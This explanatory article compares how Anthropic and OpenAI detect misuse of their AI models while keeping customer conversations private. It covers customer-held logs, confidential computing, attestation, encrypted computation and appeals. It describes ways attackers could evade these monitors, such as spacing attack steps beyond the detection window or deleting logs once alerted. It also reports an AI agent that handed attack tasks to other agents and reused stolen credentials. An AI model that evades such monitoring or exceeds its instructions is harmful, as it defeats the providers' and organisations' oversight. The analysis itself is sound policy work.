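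Anthropic's automated system reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen passwords, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor replies. The bank's security team can then look up the flagged conversations in its own storage. The team reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

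This wider view is meant for cases like one described in Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is. If it covers a week, an attacker could keep the steps of an attack out of the same window by sending one every ten days. Public accounts differ on how long customers must keep their logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written before Anthropic's full announcement, reported that the 30-day requirement would remain. The Stack later reported that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies". This matters because Anthropic's software can't compare this week's requests with logs the customer has already deleted.

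EFS entered public beta on November 23, 2026, for eligible organisations. Customers can use it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's is planned. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, so customers have to trust Anthropic to have designed the detection well and Amazon or Google to run it honestly.

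Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer, and have to pay somebody to investigate the alerts. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and automated-only review are separate options, so a business that keeps its own logs should check that it has also turned off review by Anthropic's staff.

### How OpenAI's system differs

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI announced on August 19, 2026, analyses related requests together and lets customers keep the text on their own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

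The main difference is that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to restrict the customer's access without seeing what anybody wrote.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure or, in a planned option, OpenAI's |
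| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or replies | The full alert |
| What the AI company learns | What the customer's team reports after its review | The category and severity of the alert |
| Can the AI company's staff read flagged text? | No | No, unless the customer shares it; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception |
| Status | Public beta since November 23, 2026 | In tests with early customers in August; OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September |

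Both companies stress that their employees can't read the text, but their software has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this distinction and notes that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company says it cannot see. A business therefore has to trust that the software sends back only what the company has promised.

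Even a very short alert can reveal something sensitive. If OpenAI used 20 categories and five levels of severity, each alert would be one of 100 possible messages, which is far too little information to reproduce a conversation. But if one category were "asks about abortion", a single alert could reveal the most private thing a person had typed. Privacy depends as much on the categories as on the encryption, so customers would be safer if the companies published the categories and announced any additions.

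Under its older zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, Anthropic already keeps short signals, namely the results of its safety classifiers, but not the prompts that produced them. The newer systems apply the same idea to patterns that develop over many requests.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password. The customer is the victim and wants to stop the thief, and its security team knows whether the employee was working at three in the morning. The alerts can also help catch an employee who is attacking other companies from work.

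Software that alerts the customer to suspected misuse works badly if the customer is the attacker. Suppose a criminal group registers a security firm, passes the identity checks and uses Claude to break into hospitals. An alert would warn the group that it had been detected. The group could then claim the work was an authorised test, and delete the logs or cut off the software's access to them.

OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI receives a signal that the customer doesn't control, and it can cut off access without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a Safety Case or lies about it. Anthropic can still block individual requests with its live classifiers and choose which organisations may use EFS. This makes it important to vet those organisations carefully, so customers who want more privacy for their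 prompts have to reveal more about who they are.

Separate logs also make it harder to notice one campaign spread over many customers. Anthropic caught the mass copying of Claude partly by noticing near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts. To find such a campaign in separate logs, the software has to access many companies' storage or collect a fingerprint of each prompt in one place. Fingerprints reveal less than full text, but collecting them creates a new central record. The difficulty of detecting these campaigns may not be a serious problem at present, since the copying relied mostly on fraudulent accounts that would be unlikely to qualify for either system.

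Customer-held logs can leave employees with less privacy. Someone who asks a work chatbot about depression might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the question than their company's security team, who know them and may talk to their manager. EFS lets employers decide who reads flagged conversations, so employees' privacy depends mainly on their employer's rules.

The logs could also still be stolen or demanded in court. Someone suing a hospital could demand the hospital's Claude logs directly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether a court could obtain customer-held logs in a lawsuit against the AI company, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Under ordinary ZDR, the AI company would keep no such logs, although the hospital might keep its own.

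### Sealed hardware

The AI company normally has to process a prompt as readable text on its machines to answer it, no matter who stores the logs. Confidential computing protects the text during processing by using isolated hardware that keeps the data encrypted in memory, so an engineer who controls the server should see only scrambled data.

The customer needs evidence that the prompt is going to such a machine and not to an ordinary one. Attestation provides it:

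1. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software.
2. The customer's device sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't reply with an old proof.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint, the random number and an encryption key. It uses a secret signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If both are right, it encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it.

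A valid signature proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. The program could copy every prompt to a hidden server. Outsiders can rule this out only if they can read the source code, build the program themselves and get the same fingerprint.

OpenAI began testing this approach, which it calls Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is an early "alpha" product with no general release date, and that OpenAI is still adding the computing capacity it needs. Private Safety Processing accompanies it, so OpenAI intends to keep looking for misuse even when its engineers can't see the prompts.

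Apple, Meta and Google introduced similar systems earlier. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta's Private Processing can summarise WhatsApp messages, and Google's Private AI Compute runs AI features on Google's own chips. All three companies say even they cannot read the data.

At the end of 2025, outsiders could only partly check these claims. Apple had published some of the security-critical source code. Meta had commissioned a review from the security firm Trail of Bits, which warned that outsiders could not reproduce the programs exactly and so might miss a hidden backdoor. Google had published a summary of an audit, but not its source code.

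In Meta's system, a second model inside the sealed hardware checks summaries against Meta's rules, which shows that monitoring can take place there. But a harmful summary of a family chat is much less dangerous than a working exploit for a bank. OpenAI is trying to protect more powerful models, so it needs better detection and will probably want more information to leave the sealed hardware.

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware protections that confidential computing relies on, in some cases with cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. These attacks are still much harder than opening a conversation in an ordinary database, so confidential computing does improve privacy.

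Frequent updates are another difficulty. A provider may need to change its classifier within hours of a new attack, and each change produces a new fingerprint. If customers' devices accept every update automatically, the provider could add a program that reveals more. Inspecting each update first leaves the old classifier running while attackers exploit its weakness. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved challenges. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, so the company evidently recognises the problem. A public log of every approved program would at least let outsiders discover a harmful update later.

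### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. A language model is mostly a long series of additions and multiplications, so in principle a provider could run one on a prompt it cannot read.

Companies already use the method for small tasks. An iPhone can encrypt an incoming phone number and ask a server whether it belongs to a known business or spammer. The server searches its list and returns an encrypted result without learning who called.

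Language models are much harder to run under encryption. In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2024) ran an encrypted version of BERT, a small model from 2018 that can classify text. It took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, on one graphics chip. The same job takes a few milliseconds without encryption, so encryption made it on the order of 100,000 times slower.

At that speed, checking a million such passages a day would take about 7,000 chips running constantly. That figure is for a small classifier, and the models that write the replies are thousands of times larger. Better methods and specialised chips should make encrypted computation faster, but not fast enough to replace confidential computing for leading models soon.

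Encryption of this kind also creates a monitoring problem that faster chips won't solve. The classifier's verdict is encrypted and the user holds the key, so someone misusing the model could decline to decrypt it. The provider could withhold the model's answer until the user's device decrypts the verdict and proves it did so correctly. That would work for blocking a request, but it adds more computation and lets an attacker see immediately which prompts trigger the classifier.

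### Appeals when the provider cannot see the evidence

Because misuse is rare, a system that hides conversations from staff can still flag innocent people. Those customers may then have to defend conversations that the AI company has never read.

Under Private Safety Processing, a customer can investigate an alert using its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant text. For example, a software company could show that a suspicious request came from a contracted security test and attach the client's permission. OpenAI sees nothing unless the customer appeals, which protects the many customers whose alerts never lead to a restriction.

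Some customers can't make that choice freely. A law firm may have no right to reveal a client's file, and a hospital may need a patient's consent. If OpenAI restricts their access by mistake, they have to either give up the secrecy they were paying for or accept the restriction. A customer could redact the names, but that might also remove the details that prove its innocence.

The provider has a problem too, since a guilty customer could submit an edited conversation. The system could guard against this by giving OpenAI a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation when it takes place. If the customer later submits the text, OpenAI can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches. The system would have to mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, so that OpenAI couldn't work out short prompts by testing guesses against it.

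If a customer is not allowed to show its records to OpenAI, an independent reviewer could read the flagged conversation on the customer's premises and tell OpenAI only whether the alert was correct. The reviewer might be a lawyer or doctor with the right clearance. This would be slow and expensive, but reasonable when a hospital or bank could lose a system it depends on.

### How much detection privacy costs

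Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a detection rate for its private system or compared it with ordinary monitoring, so it is unknown whether they catch fewer attackers when their staff can't read the logs. The private systems could be better at clearing false alarms, because a bank's security team, for example, knows the bank's business and may understand activity that would puzzle an outsider.

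The technical documents leave large gaps. Anthropic published a technical paper on its June retention rule, but its announcement of the change gave few details of how EFS would work. OpenAI promised a white paper on Private Safety Processing for September 2026. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared.

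Staged attacks could show how much misuse ordinary monitoring misses, and could also compare a system in which staff read conversations with a private one in which they don't. A company would run both systems on the same test traffic, with some attacks spread over several weeks, and compare how many attacks each one caught, how long this took and how many harmless test accounts each one flagged. If the private system caught nearly as many attacks, the company would find it hard to justify letting its staff read anyone's logs.

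### Why consumers are left out

Neither business system covers people with ordinary ChatGPT or Claude accounts, and they can't get zero data retention. Their questions about something as private as a miscarriage therefore get less protection than a bank employee's questions about a spreadsheet.

Customer-held logs don't suit consumer accounts very well, which partly explains this gap. An individual has no security team to investigate an alert, and an alert sent to a lone attacker would only warn them.

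Confidential computing has no such limitation, as Apple's and Meta's systems for ordinary phone users show. A provider could run its classifiers inside the sealed hardware and receive only a category and severity for each flagged account. It could then block a request or suspend the account, and ask to see the text only if the user appealed. But for a threat of violence, the provider would have to decide whether a reviewer may read the conversation without the user's agreement, since police can do little with a severity score.

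OpenAI appears to be working towards something like this. In a job advertisement, it describes a team building private inference and storage for ChatGPT and the API, to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI".
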